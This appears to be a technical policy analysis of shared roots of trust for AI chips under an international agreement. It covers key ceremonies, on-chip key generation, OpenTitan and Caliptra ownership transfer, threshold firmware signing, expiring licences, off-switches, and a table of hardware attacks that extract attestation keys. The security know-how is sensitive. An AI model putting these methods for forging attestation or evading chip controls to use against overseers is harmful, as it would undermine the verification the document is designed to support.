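PTI chose its quorums so that the chance of finding enough people willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. The officers provide only a small part of this protection. The chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is

Σ C(7, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁷⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.004, for i from 3 to 7

or about 1 in 270. The rest comes from the administrator, the witness and the two controllers, who work for ICANN or PTI. The calculation also treats each person's honesty as independent. A government that can give orders to all four staff members removes most of the protection at once.

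That government could also reach the officers' credentials. They stay in deposit boxes inside the safe, in the same building as the modules, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) openly sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344. The safe can be drilled, as the locksmith showed in 2020. The key's main protection from the state where it is kept is that a raid would be hard to hide.

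American law governs the whole operation. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) is an agreement between two Californian non-profits, and ICANN's *Naming Function Agreement* (2016), a draft from July of that year, required all primary operations and systems to stay in the United States. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) counts private keys as confidential information, which the operator may disclose in response to legal process. The modules release the key only in encrypted form, which limits what a court could obtain in practice. In 2025 a network engineer publicly urged ICANN to move one of the sites to a country such as Switzerland or Singapore.

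ICANN has shown some independence. When Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's internet domains after the 2022 invasion, it refused within days. But the stakes were lower than they would be in an agreement on AI, because network operators in Russia or China can configure their own computers to ignore the American-held key and still use the internet. A state whose chips need a valid certificate to count as lawful would not have that choice.

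Under this precedent, a rival could expect a role like the Chinese share holder's. That person can watch and report, but five of the other six share holders can reconstruct the backup key without them. No witness can see how the module generates the key. PTI buys its hardware directly from the manufacturer and transports it in tamper-evident bags, which guards against tampering in transit but not against the manufacturer. The old modules were Keyper models, and the new ones come from Thales, a French company. If a module's random numbers were predictable to its maker, the maker could work out the root key even if the ceremony went perfectly.

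Distributed key generation solves this problem, because each state can use modules it built itself. Two rivals should therefore copy the script, cameras and sealed bags from DNSSEC's key ceremony, but keep each half of the key on its owner's territory. They could use the joint key as F, the provisioning key that certifies each chip's identity key D, so that neither state could certify a false chip alone.

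### From one key to millions

PTI's module signs about 36 sets of keys a year, but a company that sells five million AI chips a year needs a new certificate about every six seconds. The two states could manage this volume by having their computers sign automatically, or by holding a ceremony to sign one hash that covers a whole batch. With a tree of hashes, a single signature can certify a million device keys, and each chip needs to store only 20 extra hashes to prove that its key was in the batch.

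However, a signature made with F can't show that D exists only inside a chip, which depends on how D got there.

The simplest method is for the factory to inject D. Anyone who runs the equipment or breaks into it can keep a copy or choose a weak key. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, based on documents Snowden leaked, that British and American spies had broken into Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, to steal the keys it put in them. Gemalto accepted that an intrusion had probably happened but denied a massive theft of keys. Thales bought Gemalto in 2019 and acquired the product line that the root key's new modules come from.

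Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, offers partial protection. The chip's owner can burn extra random bits into it after delivery, and the chip derives a second identity key from these bits and the factory secret. A vendor that kept the factory secret can't calculate the second key. But the first key is normally used to certify the second, so the vendor could still certify a fake one. To rule this out, the verifier would have to be present when the chip produced its new public key.

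The chip can instead generate D itself and release only the public half. Nobody at the factory sees the secret, but everyone depends on the chip's random-number generator. The dopant-level Trojan that Becker and colleagues described in 2013 could cut the unpredictability of such a generator from 128 bits to 32 while its output still passed standard tests. An attacker who tried a million keys a second could test all 2³² possibilities in just over an hour.

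Accidents can have the same effect. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certified security chips using a software library from the German company Infineon had been producing RSA keys with a hidden pattern, which let anyone with enough computing power calculate the private key from the public one. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

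The states can guard against a bad generator by contributing to each chip's key themselves. Suppose the chip picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16, using the same small numbers as before. P then sends it 3 and V sends it 6, each from its own equipment, and the chip adds all three. P and V publish only 8 and 18. The chip's final public key must be

16 × 8 × 18 = 4 (mod 23)

so both states can check from outside that the chip used their numbers. A vendor in V that had predicted the chip's 4 would still need P's 3. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method in small login tokens, so that a token with a backdoor could not choose its own weak keys. The method can't stop a malicious chip from leaking the finished key later, for instance through a subliminal channel in its signatures. Nor does it prove that the device answering is a chip and not a laptop, so inspectors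 would have to watch each chip take part.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip regenerate its key at each start-up instead of storing it. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny, uncontrolled differences between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time. The chip turns this pattern into a key, using error correction because some cells are unreliable. If each cell is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five cells is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. Real designs use stronger codes.

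Nobody picks the PUF's pattern, and even the foundry would find it hard to control. But someone may be able to read it out when the chip is first set up. An operator with a good laboratory may also be able to read it later, since in 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the pattern from one chip and reproduced it on another with a focused ion beam. A dishonest designer could more easily replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates random-looking bits from a number the designer knows. Tests of the output would not reveal the substitution, but an audit of the layout might, because memory cells look nothing like a cipher circuit.

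| How the chip gets its key | Who could learn it | Who could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory injects it | Whoever runs or breaks into the equipment | The same people |
| Chip generates it | The designer, through a weak generator or a leak | The designer, or a foundry that alters the doping |
| Chip generates it with numbers from both states | The designer, if the chip leaks | Nobody, if one contributor is honest and all commit first |
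| PUF | Whoever reads it at set-up; an operator with a laboratory | The designer, by installing a fake |

An operator with a good laboratory may be able to extract a key made by any of these methods. Generating the key on the chip with numbers from both states looks best for rivals, provided they have audited the chip for leaks.

The verifier doesn't strictly need a joint root key for chips it has watched being set up. It can record each chip's public key itself, and ten million 32-byte keys take up only 320 megabytes. A jointly signed certificate is more useful to countries that had no inspectors present at the setup.

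## What control does the vendor keep when ownership of a root of trust passes to the buyer?

Even if two states jointly certify a chip's identity key, the chip will still run whatever firmware its vendor signs. Ownership transfer is meant to change this by replacing the keys that determine which software a root of trust accepts. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* defines a firmware owner as whoever controls what may run on the device, whether or not they wrote the firmware. The vendor is usually the first owner, because it installs its own key before selling the device.

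OpenTitan and Caliptra both let a buyer install keys. An OpenTitan owner can write its own firmware, which runs on top of a layer the chip maker controls, but a Caliptra owner can only accept or refuse firmware the vendor has signed.

### OpenTitan

An OpenTitan chip's boot ROM checks a second piece of start-up code, ROM_EXT, which is stored in rewritable memory and signed by the chip maker. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's firmware, and also carries out every change of ownership.

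Each owner has four kinds of key. The owner key signs a configuration file that lists the other three: an unlock key for releasing the chip, an activate key for completing a transfer, and application keys for signing firmware. In the draft procedure that OpenTitan publishes, a sale to a named buyer works like this:

1. The seller signs an unlock command that contains the buyer's public key and a nonce from the chip. After a restart, the chip will accept a new configuration only from that buyer.
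2. The buyer receives the chip and writes its own configuration, signed with its owner key, into a spare page of memory.
3. The buyer loads firmware signed with its application key into the unused half of the chip's flash memory and tries to start it. If this fails, the chip goes back to the seller's firmware.
4. If the firmware starts, the buyer signs an activation command. The chip adopts the buyer's configuration and locks itself again.

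Once the transfer is complete, the chip runs only owner firmware that the buyer has signed. The seller can cancel the transfer before the last step, but afterwards only the buyer can release the chip. The procedure burns no fuses, so a chip can change hands repeatedly. The seller can also unlock a chip for any buyer, and then whoever has the chip can claim it.

The stated aim is to transfer ownership "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer", but a chip left with no valid owner can't accept a new one until the company that configured that version of the product steps in. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the more general specification, lets the chip maker endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but doesn't let it unlock a chip that has an owner. The chip maker can also sell a version whose owner can't be changed.

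These limits on the chip maker depend on ROM_EXT, which is the chip maker's own code. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the chip maker can update ROM_EXT after manufacture by signing a new version. A version that ignored the owner's keys would therefore pass the boot ROM's check if the chip maker signed it. The chip maker would still have to get it onto the chip, which is difficult if the owner keeps the chip isolated.

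A transfer also gives the chip a new identity. The formula in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* is, in simplified form,

K = f(C, w, b)

where K is the root of the owner's keys, C is a root key that goes back to the factory, w is a secret created during the transfer, and b is a value tied to the software. A chip maker that had kept a copy of C would also need w. But ROM_EXT creates w, so the owner has to trust the chip maker's code not to choose a predictable one. The factory identity then certifies the new identity, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows the owner to add its own certificate.

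### Caliptra

Caliptra tracks ownership with a row of fuses that works as a counter, n. An even number means that no owner has locked the chip, and an odd number means that one has. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes the process:

1. The buyer sends the chip two public keys: a code key for checking firmware and a lock key for authorising later changes. This step needs no signature, and the chip forgets both keys if it loses power.
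2. The buyer signs a lock command. The chip puts the two keys in a file and seals it with a key K = f(r, n + 1), where r is a secret unique to the chip.
3. After a restart, the chip checks the file and burns one fuse, which raises the count to n + 1.
4. At every later start, the chip recalculates K from the count, checks the seal and reads the buyer's keys from the file.

To release the chip, the owner signs a random challenge with the lock key and the chip burns another fuse. The old file no longer matches the count, so nobody can use it to restore the earlier ownership. Each change uses up one fuse, so 128 fuses allow 64 rounds of locking and unlocking. (The example in the documentation gives about 128 rounds, which contradicts its own rule.)

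A buyer can instead burn a hash of its key into the chip permanently. This is simpler but leaves no remedy if the key leaks. In 2023, hackers published keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including some whose hashes were fixed in the processors of computers already sold, and MSI could not replace them.

The vendor's key remains on a Caliptra chip after the chip is locked. The boot ROM checks the vendor's signature on Caliptra's firmware and then the owner's, and it doesn't start the firmware unless both are valid. The buyer can therefore block a harmful update but can't repair a flaw unless the vendor signs the repair.

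The vendor may also be able to remove the buyer's key. If the sealed file is lost and the owner has no backup, the vendor can sign a challenge with a recovery key, which returns the chip to its unowned state. The ownership-transfer standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, includes this override. Because owners sometimes lose their keys, the standard lets vendors use the override on returned devices without the owner's permission. Vendors may let owners switch it off, but they do not have to.

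An attacker could create the same situation deliberately, since the sealed file sits in ordinary flash memory. Anyone who could corrupt the file and had the vendor's recovery key could replace the owner's key. A remote verifier could detect the change, because the chip's certificate includes a hash of the owner's key. CHIPS Alliance says the override never works on a chip whose recovery-key fuses are blank. A buyer from a rival state should insist on blank fuses and confirm that nobody can burn them later.

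### Which powers move

| Power | OpenTitan | Chip with Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the owner's firmware | Buyer | Buyer and vendor together |
| Releasing the chip to a new owner | Buyer | Buyer; also the vendor if the override works |
| Issuing an owner's certificate | Buyer | Buyer |
| Boot code in read-only memory | Vendor, fixed at manufacture | Vendor, fixed at manufacture |
| Low-level firmware or microcode | Vendor signs ROM_EXT | Vendor signs; the buyer can refuse whatever Caliptra checks |
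| Factory identity certificate | Vendor | Vendor |
| Debug unlocking | Whoever holds the returned-goods token | Whoever holds keys set at the factory, usually the vendor |
| Returned goods | Token holder, unless the chip is in its final production state | Vendor, unless the override is off |
| Revocation list for factory certificates | Vendor | Vendor |

Debug unlocking opens a port that lets an engineer control the processor from outside. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification requires the chip to erase its secrets before the port opens and to record the debug state in its certificate. If the chip follows the specification, a verifier can tell from the certificate that somebody has opened the port.

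OpenTitan allows debugging of a returned chip only after someone supplies a secret token and the hardware has erased the owner's data. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* also defines a final production state, PROD_END, from which a chip can never enter the returned-goods state. A buyer that distrusts the vendor should order chips in this state, though the vendor will then be less able to diagnose faults.

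Caliptra's factory certificate is unique to the chip, cannot be renewed and expires on the last day of the year 9999, so it will outlast any owner. A buyer can set up its own certificate authority to endorse the chip's keys, and can then recognise its own chips without the vendor's certificate. This doesn't help a foreign verifier much, because the verifier has no more reason to trust the buyer's certificate authority than the vendor's.

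### NVIDIA and Intel

NVIDIA gives buyers of its AI chips less control than either open design does, because only NVIDIA signs the H100's firmware. Customers can run its open-source checking program on their own servers, but the program still relies on NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values.

A vendor that keeps the firmware signing key can limit how well the hardware performs for its owner, as NVIDIA has done with its ordinary graphics cards. In 2014 the company began to require its signature on firmware that controlled functions such as clock speed. Volunteers were writing a free driver, Nouveau, but NVIDIA did not release the signed firmware they needed to raise the speed, so the affected cards ran slowly under that driver. Owners could write any driver they liked, but they couldn't get full performance without NVIDIA's cooperation. NVIDIA may give owners more control in future,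 since two of its employees drafted the Open Compute Project's standard for ownership transfer.

With SGX, Intel's sealed-computing technology for servers, operators can run attestation themselves, but Intel keeps control of the root. Under Intel's first scheme, customers sent attestation reports to a server that Intel ran until 2025. Under a second scheme, introduced in 2018, operators download Intel's certificates, store them locally and check the reports themselves. They can do so without telling Intel which machines they are checking or when.

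Intel still issues the certificate for each processor's key and signs the microcode. It also signs the lists of revoked certificates and current microcode versions. An operator can store these lists, but each has an expiry date. According to Intel's published design, its key-generation facility also keeps a provisioning secret for each processor, from which it can calculate the certified key. So even an operator that runs the entire service can't rule out a forged report from someone with access to Intel's records.

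The arrangement suits a bank or cloud company that wants privacy and reliability and already trusts Intel. A rival state would gain the same privacy, but it would still rely on an American company to say which processors are genuine.

### Passing approval to a verifier

Baker and colleagues suggest that key revocation could transfer the authority to approve firmware from an untrusted vendor to a chosen verifier. The chip would stop accepting the vendor's signature and accept only the verifier's. Caliptra's fuses come close to allowing this, but only if the vendor prepares for it before making the chip.

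The factory burns a hash into the chip, computed from the list of vendor keys that may sign firmware. The list has room for four conventional keys, with a separate set meant to resist quantum computers. If the list is changed, its hash no longer matches and the chip will not start. Separate fuses, which can be burned after delivery, can revoke individual keys but cannot add new ones.

The vendor would have to do at least four things:

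1. Put the verifier's public key on the list before manufacture, next to its own. If the chip also requires a quantum-resistant signature, the verifier needs a key of that type too.
2. Provide a way to burn the fuses that revoke its own keys. CHIPS Alliance leaves each vendor to design the authorisation for this, which has to be strict because an attacker could use the fuses to disable the chip.
3. Hand over the source code, build tools and documentation. A verifier with only a signing key could re-sign the vendor's existing firmware but could not inspect or repair it.
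4. Help prove that the revocation happened. The measurements that CHIPS Alliance lists for Caliptra's certificates show which vendor key approved the running firmware, but not which other keys still work. One test would be to load firmware signed with a revoked key and confirm that the chip rejects it, and only the vendor could supply that firmware.

Chips already in use are a harder case. Their vendor could sign one last piece of start-up code that accepts only firmware approved by the verifier. But unless the chip can revoke the vendor's key, the vendor could later sign start-up code without this restriction. Even if the vendor promised to destroy the key, it couldn't prove that no copy survived.

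The idea is therefore feasible for new chips from a cooperative vendor. A government that wants an agreement could order its own companies to cooperate. The idea works less well against a vendor that wants to cheat, because that vendor would still have written the boot ROM that enforces the revocation.

The prover would also object if the verifier held the only remaining key, because the verifier could approve spying firmware or refuse to approve repairs. Caliptra's second signature partly addresses this. If the verifier signed in the vendor's place and the prover signed in the owner's, neither could install new firmware alone.

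### A Chinese operator replaces the keys

Suppose a Chinese operator buys an American-designed AI chip in which a Caliptra block checks all the firmware. This is a more favourable case than the H100, which has no published procedure for installing an owner's firmware key. The operator orders the chip with the recovery-key fuses blank and takes these steps before connecting it to a network:

1. It installs and locks its own code key and lock key.
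2. It burns its own random bits into the chip to create Caliptra's second identity key.
3. It records the public half of that key in a secure room and endorses it with its own certificate authority.
4. It compiles Caliptra's open-source firmware, compares the result with the version the vendor signed, and adds its own signature if they match.
5. It sets up its own attestation service with its own reference values.

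After the operator has replaced every key that the design lets it replace, the American vendor still has its signing key, its provisioning authority and possibly a copy of the factory secret. The vendor also designed the circuit and the boot ROM.

| Condition for a shared root of trust | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The design hides nothing | No | The Caliptra block is public, but the rest of the chip is not |
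| The chip matches the design | No | New keys reveal nothing about the silicon |
| No single party knows the root secrets | Partly | A copy of the factory secret no longer gives the second identity key, but the vendor can still certify a false chip |
| No single party can change the firmware | Yes, if the hardware is honest | Every new version needs an American and a Chinese signature |
| No single party can disable the device | No | The vendor can revoke the factory certificate, and nobody has ruled out a hidden off switch |

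The fourth condition protects the operator if Washington orders the vendor to sign firmware with a backdoor, because the operator could refuse it and keep running the old version. However, how well the operator can judge new firmware depends on how well it can inspect it. It can rebuild Caliptra's own firmware from source, but it would probably have to approve the AI chip's other firmware as a closed binary.

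An agreement could improve on the third condition by requiring both the vendor and the operator to certify the same identity key, which would have much the same effect as a jointly generated provisioning key. But either government could then block a chip by withdrawing its certificate, so the agreement would need a rule that chips already admitted stay lawful unless both sides agree to remove them.

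## Who signs the firmware, and what happens when one side refuses?

Caliptra starts new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. An agreement on AI chips could similarly make each participating state or bloc an approver, and the chips would install an update only after enough approvers had signed it. No approver acting alone could then slip a backdoor into the firmware. But depending on how many signatures the chips require, one approver might be able to block a repair that everyone else wants.

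### How a chip counts signatures

In threshold signing, any k of n key holders can approve an update together. The simplest version stores all n public keys in the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for it:

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware.
2. Go through the attached signatures, skipping any signer who is not on the list or whom the program has already counted.
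3. Check each remaining signature against that signer's public key, and add one to the count if it is valid.
4. Accept the firmware when the count reaches k.

Without the check for repeated signers, one approver could sign k times. The Trezor One, a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys, has the same safeguard. According to Trezor, the device's firmware must carry three signatures from three different keys.

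The approvers can also jointly generate a single private key and use their shares of it to make one ordinary signature. The chip then stores only one public key, and the signature doesn't show who took part. Later Trezor models use an intermediate method, with one combined signature and an extra byte that shows whose keys were used.

Separate signatures suit rivals better, because everyone can see who approved which version. They also work with any signature scheme, including the quantum-resistant ones that Petrie and Aarne recommend. According to CHIPS Alliance, one quantum-resistant signature that Caliptra accepts is 4,627 bytes, so three would add only about 14 kilobytes.

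Several software projects already require more than one signer. The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for secure updates that grew out of work for the anonymity network Tor. According to the design, an attacker who steals fewer keys than the required number can't use them to send out a false update. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes using a quorum of root keys to authorize the keys for everyday signing.

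The signers in these projects want the same outcome, so a missing signature usually means that someone is ill or has lost a key. But a government might withhold its signature to get something in return.

A signing rule also depends on the code that enforces it. Trezor's *Bug in multisig verification* describes a flaw, resolved in September 2026, where retrying an update on one model could skip the checks on the firmware's header, which contains the signatures.

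### Three blocs and one repair

Suppose an American, a Chinese and a European bloc can each sign firmware. Engineers find a flaw that lets operators hide large training runs, and write a fix. If the chips require all three signatures, any bloc can hold up the fix, perhaps until the others lift an export control. If the chips require only two, the fix can go ahead without the third bloc, but the American and European blocs could also sign firmware that slows down a type of chip used mainly in China.

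With a threshold of k out of n, the smallest group that can block an update has

b = n − k + 1

members. Since k + b is always n + 1, any change that makes it harder to impose a rule makes it easier to block one.

| Signatures needed | Who can impose a rule | Who can block a repair | If one bloc loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any bloc alone | Only all three together | Updates continue |
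| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs | Updates continue |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any bloc alone | Updates stop |

If two rival governments are the only signers, either one signature is enough to approve firmware and each can rewrite the rules alone, or both must sign and each has a veto. Adding a third signer makes majority rule possible, but the third signer decides when the rivals disagree, so both would care a great deal about who it was.

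Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. The United States might fear that a majority would throttle its chips until it shared its technology, and China might fear a majority made up of American allies. Under weighted voting, a state that holds n − k + 1 of the votes can block approval on its own. Aarne and Petrie put the figure at n − k, which is one vote too few. They suggest smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

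A state that isn't sure whether it would usually be in the majority might accept being outvoted, since the same rule would restrain every other state. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this, because each can guess who would vote against it.

The chips could require more signatures for some updates than for others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small majority might be enough to change a number within a fixed range, while a change to the whole system would need more signatures. Two blocs could then adjust a limit on training, for instance, but not rewrite the code that enforces it. This doesn't help with most repairs, because repairs and new restrictions both arrive as changed code, and the chip has no way to distinguish them.

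An update can also change the list of signers. If two signatures were enough, two blocs could remove the third and then control its chips without its consent. Changes to the signing rule therefore need the highest threshold of any update.

### Firmware that expires

Aarne and Petrie propose a scheme in which all approvers must sign a new firmware version. Each version has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, and a chip locks down if its version expires. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version's lifetime.

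Requiring everyone's signature prevents a majority from turning the rules against one state. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the chips guard against it. Adding approvers makes this worse because a larger group takes longer to agree and is more likely to include one willing to take the risk.

Expiry deals with operators who want to keep the old rules. A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues point out that the only reliable remote off switch is one in which the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission.

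In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) applies this idea in hardware. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control some essential function. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls with every operation. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. But if a chip lost power during a dispute over licences, it could not start again until the approvers issued a new licence.

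Expiry has milder consequences in ordinary software than under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, in which a missed update would stop the chip. The Update Framework uses expiry against "freeze attacks", in which an attacker keeps sending a computer old information to hide new updates. The project regularly signs a short-lived message, called a heartbeat, and a computer that stops receiving heartbeats can detect that something is wrong. Sigstore calls them "by far the most controversial part" of the design, even though a missed heartbeat normally stops only the updates.

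This could lock down every bloc's chips at once. Suppose firmware version 7 expires on 31 March and the three blocs can't agree on version 8. On 1 April the chips lock down in all three, including any that run hospitals or banks. The bloc that relies least on these chips, or has the largest stock of older chips without the mechanism, can wait longest and so demand the most. A bloc that had secretly found a way around the lock could refuse to sign and keep its own chips running.

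The chips could also be locked down by accident. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the licensing keys would disable the chips permanently, because the matching public keys are part of the circuit. If every licence needed three signatures, losing one bloc's key would have the same effect. Each bloc could keep backups in several places, but each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the key.

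An operator can ignore a new rule until its current policy expires, so a three-month lifetime allows a delay of up to three months. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, suggests that the approvers should be able to update policies perhaps every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency. An isolated data centre could receive these updates through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. But if policies also expired that quickly, a failed negotiation or a broken connection could stop the chips within minutes.

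The chip must also measure time without relying on its owner. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles. With a counter, an operator could leave chips idle and keep their permitted use for after the rules had changed.

### Extending the old version

Letting some approvers extend version 7 gives the blocs more time to negotiate. If one signature is enough, no bloc can cause a lock-down alone. But one bloc can then cheat by signing twice:

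1. All three blocs sign version 8, which lowers the limit on training runs.
2. One bloc secretly signs an extension of version 7.
3. It installs version 8 in the data centres that inspectors visit.
4. It keeps version 7 on chips in a hidden data centre, where they have no way of knowing that version 8 exists.

If an extension needs two signatures, the cheating bloc needs an accomplice. But two blocs can then refuse to extend version 7 and make demands of the third. The formula for updates applies here too, so requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder but also makes a lock-down easier to cause.

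Aarne and Petrie consider two further remedies, one of which is for chips to report which version they are running. This would expose version 7 on any chip that reported, but the bloc could claim that the hidden chips had been lost in transit.

The other option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The other blocs would have to believe that this processor worked as described and that nobody had kept a copy of the key. They would need to trust a rival's hardware to trust the signatures that control their own. The same problem arises if a bloc wants to prove that it has not signed something. According to Petrie and Aarne, such proof would probably take evidence from every device that holds the bloc's key.

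The chips could instead accept an extension only with receipts from the other blocs showing that they had seen it. But a bloc could then regain its veto by withholding its receipt.

### Rollback protection

An operator could install version 8 of the firmware, prove this to inspectors and then return to version 7. With rollback protection, the chip prevents this by storing the lowest version number it will accept. Caliptra stores this number in 128 fuses, so it can rise at most 128 times. The fuses would last 32 years if the number rose every three months, but less than a day if it rose every ten minutes. Policies that change often would need a counter in rewritable memory, which is harder to protect because an operator might copy the old contents back. Caliptra also has a fuse that switches off the version check, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had burned it.

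Rollback protection creates two problems. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, nobody can go back to version 7 without a new release, which again needs every approver's signature. And a bloc that delays installing version 8 gains an advantage, because it can use version 7's looser rules until that version expires, while the blocs that installed version 8 promptly can't return to them.

### Limits on the signers

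A fallback ruleset would let expired chips keep doing some things instead of locking down completely. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as long as the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one. It could also allow specific jobs that the approvers had signed as safe, such as running an existing model with its safeguards in place.

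A good fallback would make a veto less destructive, since hospitals could keep using their AI systems while governments argued about research. It could even make extensions unnecessary. But a loophole in the fallback might stay open for the life of the chip, because the approvers could not force users to fix it. A model that looked safe when they approved it might also prove dangerous later. Aarne and Petrie think early versions would probably have to do without a fallback because one is so hard to build. They also doubt that a major state would accept even a good one, because the state could not do frontier research until the dispute ended.

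Approvers might also want to limit future policies. Dalrymple's design would let an update permanently rule out certain policies, so that a government could promise never to use the mechanism for some purpose. This would make majority voting safer for the minority. But the most useful promise, not to disadvantage any particular state, is very hard to express as code. For example, a limit on the power used by one type of chip might be a sensible precaution or an attack on the country that makes the chip.

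Aarne and Petrie find a ratchet more practical, in which the rules start strict and can only become looser. The chips don't need to judge whether a new rule is looser, because operators can decide whether to install it. This protects operators against abusive new rules, but nobody can add a restriction when evidence of a new danger appears, or make operators install a security fix.

### The case for and against a veto

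Aarne and Petrie treat hostage-taking as a problem to solve, but they also consider the case for a veto. If AI could threaten every country, perhaps its development should continue only while all the major parties consent. A state that was falling behind could also use its veto to press for stricter safety measures or a share of the benefits.

Several proposals include this kind of control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the chips for a training run start only after all parties have cryptographically approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes time-limited licences that governments or an international body could use as a pause button. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, six of which include kill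 switches or firmware-based licensing. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not objections about sovereignty, which are the main obstacle here.

Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one authority the power to disable chips remotely. Sharing that power among several governments might make it more acceptable, but Ansari found that nobody had designed such a system in detail. No prototype exists for joint approval of training runs either, and it is unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. A government could stop a project by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal, but counting silence as consent could let someone get a project approved by cutting off that government's communications.

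Much of the disagreement depends on what the chips do while the approvers are deadlocked. A veto preserves the current rules if the old firmware keeps running, but if that firmware expires, one party can disable the chips by vetoing its replacement, which violates the condition that no single party can disable them.

The case for a veto is most convincing when the veto covers only research chips and everyday services continue under a fallback. A deadlock would then pause the development of new models, which is what supporters of the veto want. A state could still abuse the veto by stopping its rivals' research for reasons unrelated to safety.

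If any one approver can issue a licence, a chip can be disabled only if all of them refuse. But each government would license its own chips, so the licences would help against smugglers and thieves without restraining the governments themselves.

Expiry is unnecessary if the agreement requires only truthful reports. Petrie and Aarne note that operators can then install updates voluntarily, since each report shows which firmware version produced it. If one state refused to sign an update, the old version would keep running, and the other states could decide whether to keep accepting its reports. The states would lose automatic enforcement but avoid the risk of a collective lock-down.

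### Signing code that one side compiled

A signature shows that a government approved a file, not that it knew what was in it. If an American company compiled the firmware and the other blocs received only the binary, three signatures would provide little more assurance than one, because testing would probably miss a well-made backdoor.

Reproducible builds address part of this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler records the time or processes files in a different order, so developers have to fix all such details in advance. Trezor's *Reproducible build* describes how anyone can check the company's firmware:

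1. Download the public source code for the version in question.
2. Compile it with a script that sets up the same tools on any ordinary Linux computer.
3. Download the official firmware and replace its signature with zeros, since the home-made copy has none.
4. Compare the hashes of the two files.

For AI chips, each bloc would read the firmware's source code, compile it on its own computers and sign the result only if its hash matched the other blocs' hashes. The other blocs would catch a company that added something while compiling, unless they all skipped the check.

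Even if all three blocs' hashes match, the source code could contain a backdoor. A corrupted compiler could also have added one if all three used the same compiler, as a reproducible build normally requires. Wheeler's double-compiling method would reduce that second risk.

Each bloc also needs the complete source, which a vendor may not want to reveal. Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware may be harder to audit on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. If the vendor agreed to open only the code that enforces the rules, three governments could read, compile and sign that part. The vendor could still change the rest of the chip's firmware on its own, including code that controls what data the jointly signed part receives.

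## What if one side finds a flaw and keeps it secret?

Firmware that three governments have read, compiled and signed will probably still contain mistakes that none of them noticed, and in a shared root of trust those mistakes are in everyone's chips. A government that finds one can tell the others so that they can all fix it, or keep it secret and exploit it. A flaw that lets an operator forge reports or escape the agreed rules would help a prover cheat, while one that lets an outsider read data or stop the chip would help a foreign intelligence agency.

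### How often this hardware fails

Intel's product security report for 2024 counted 374 vulnerabilities: 272 in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. A high count partly reflects how hard a company looks for flaws, but even an experienced vendor ships hundreds of them.

Researchers broke confidential computing, the sealed mode that customers check through attestation, several times in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which both need physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two others from that year, the physical attack WireTap and Heracles, which requires only control of the host's software. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrated a software-only way to extract a root secret from an AMD server processor of the first generation to support the company's current sealed mode.

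This table compares some of these attacks with two older flaws in start-up and update checks.

| Flaw | Equipment cost | Access needed | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Tegra X1 boot ROM (2018) | A few dollars | Physical | Full control of start-up | New chips |
| AMD microcode check (2025) | None | Administrator | Attacker can load its own microcode | Firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Physical | Reads sealed data on Intel servers, defeats attestation on AMD ones | New chips |
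| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical | Extracts an Intel attestation key | New chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical | Extracts attestation keys from newer Intel servers and secrets from AMD ones | New chips |
| AMD root secret (2026) | None | Software only | Forged proof that a chip is up to date | None once a chip's secret has leaked |

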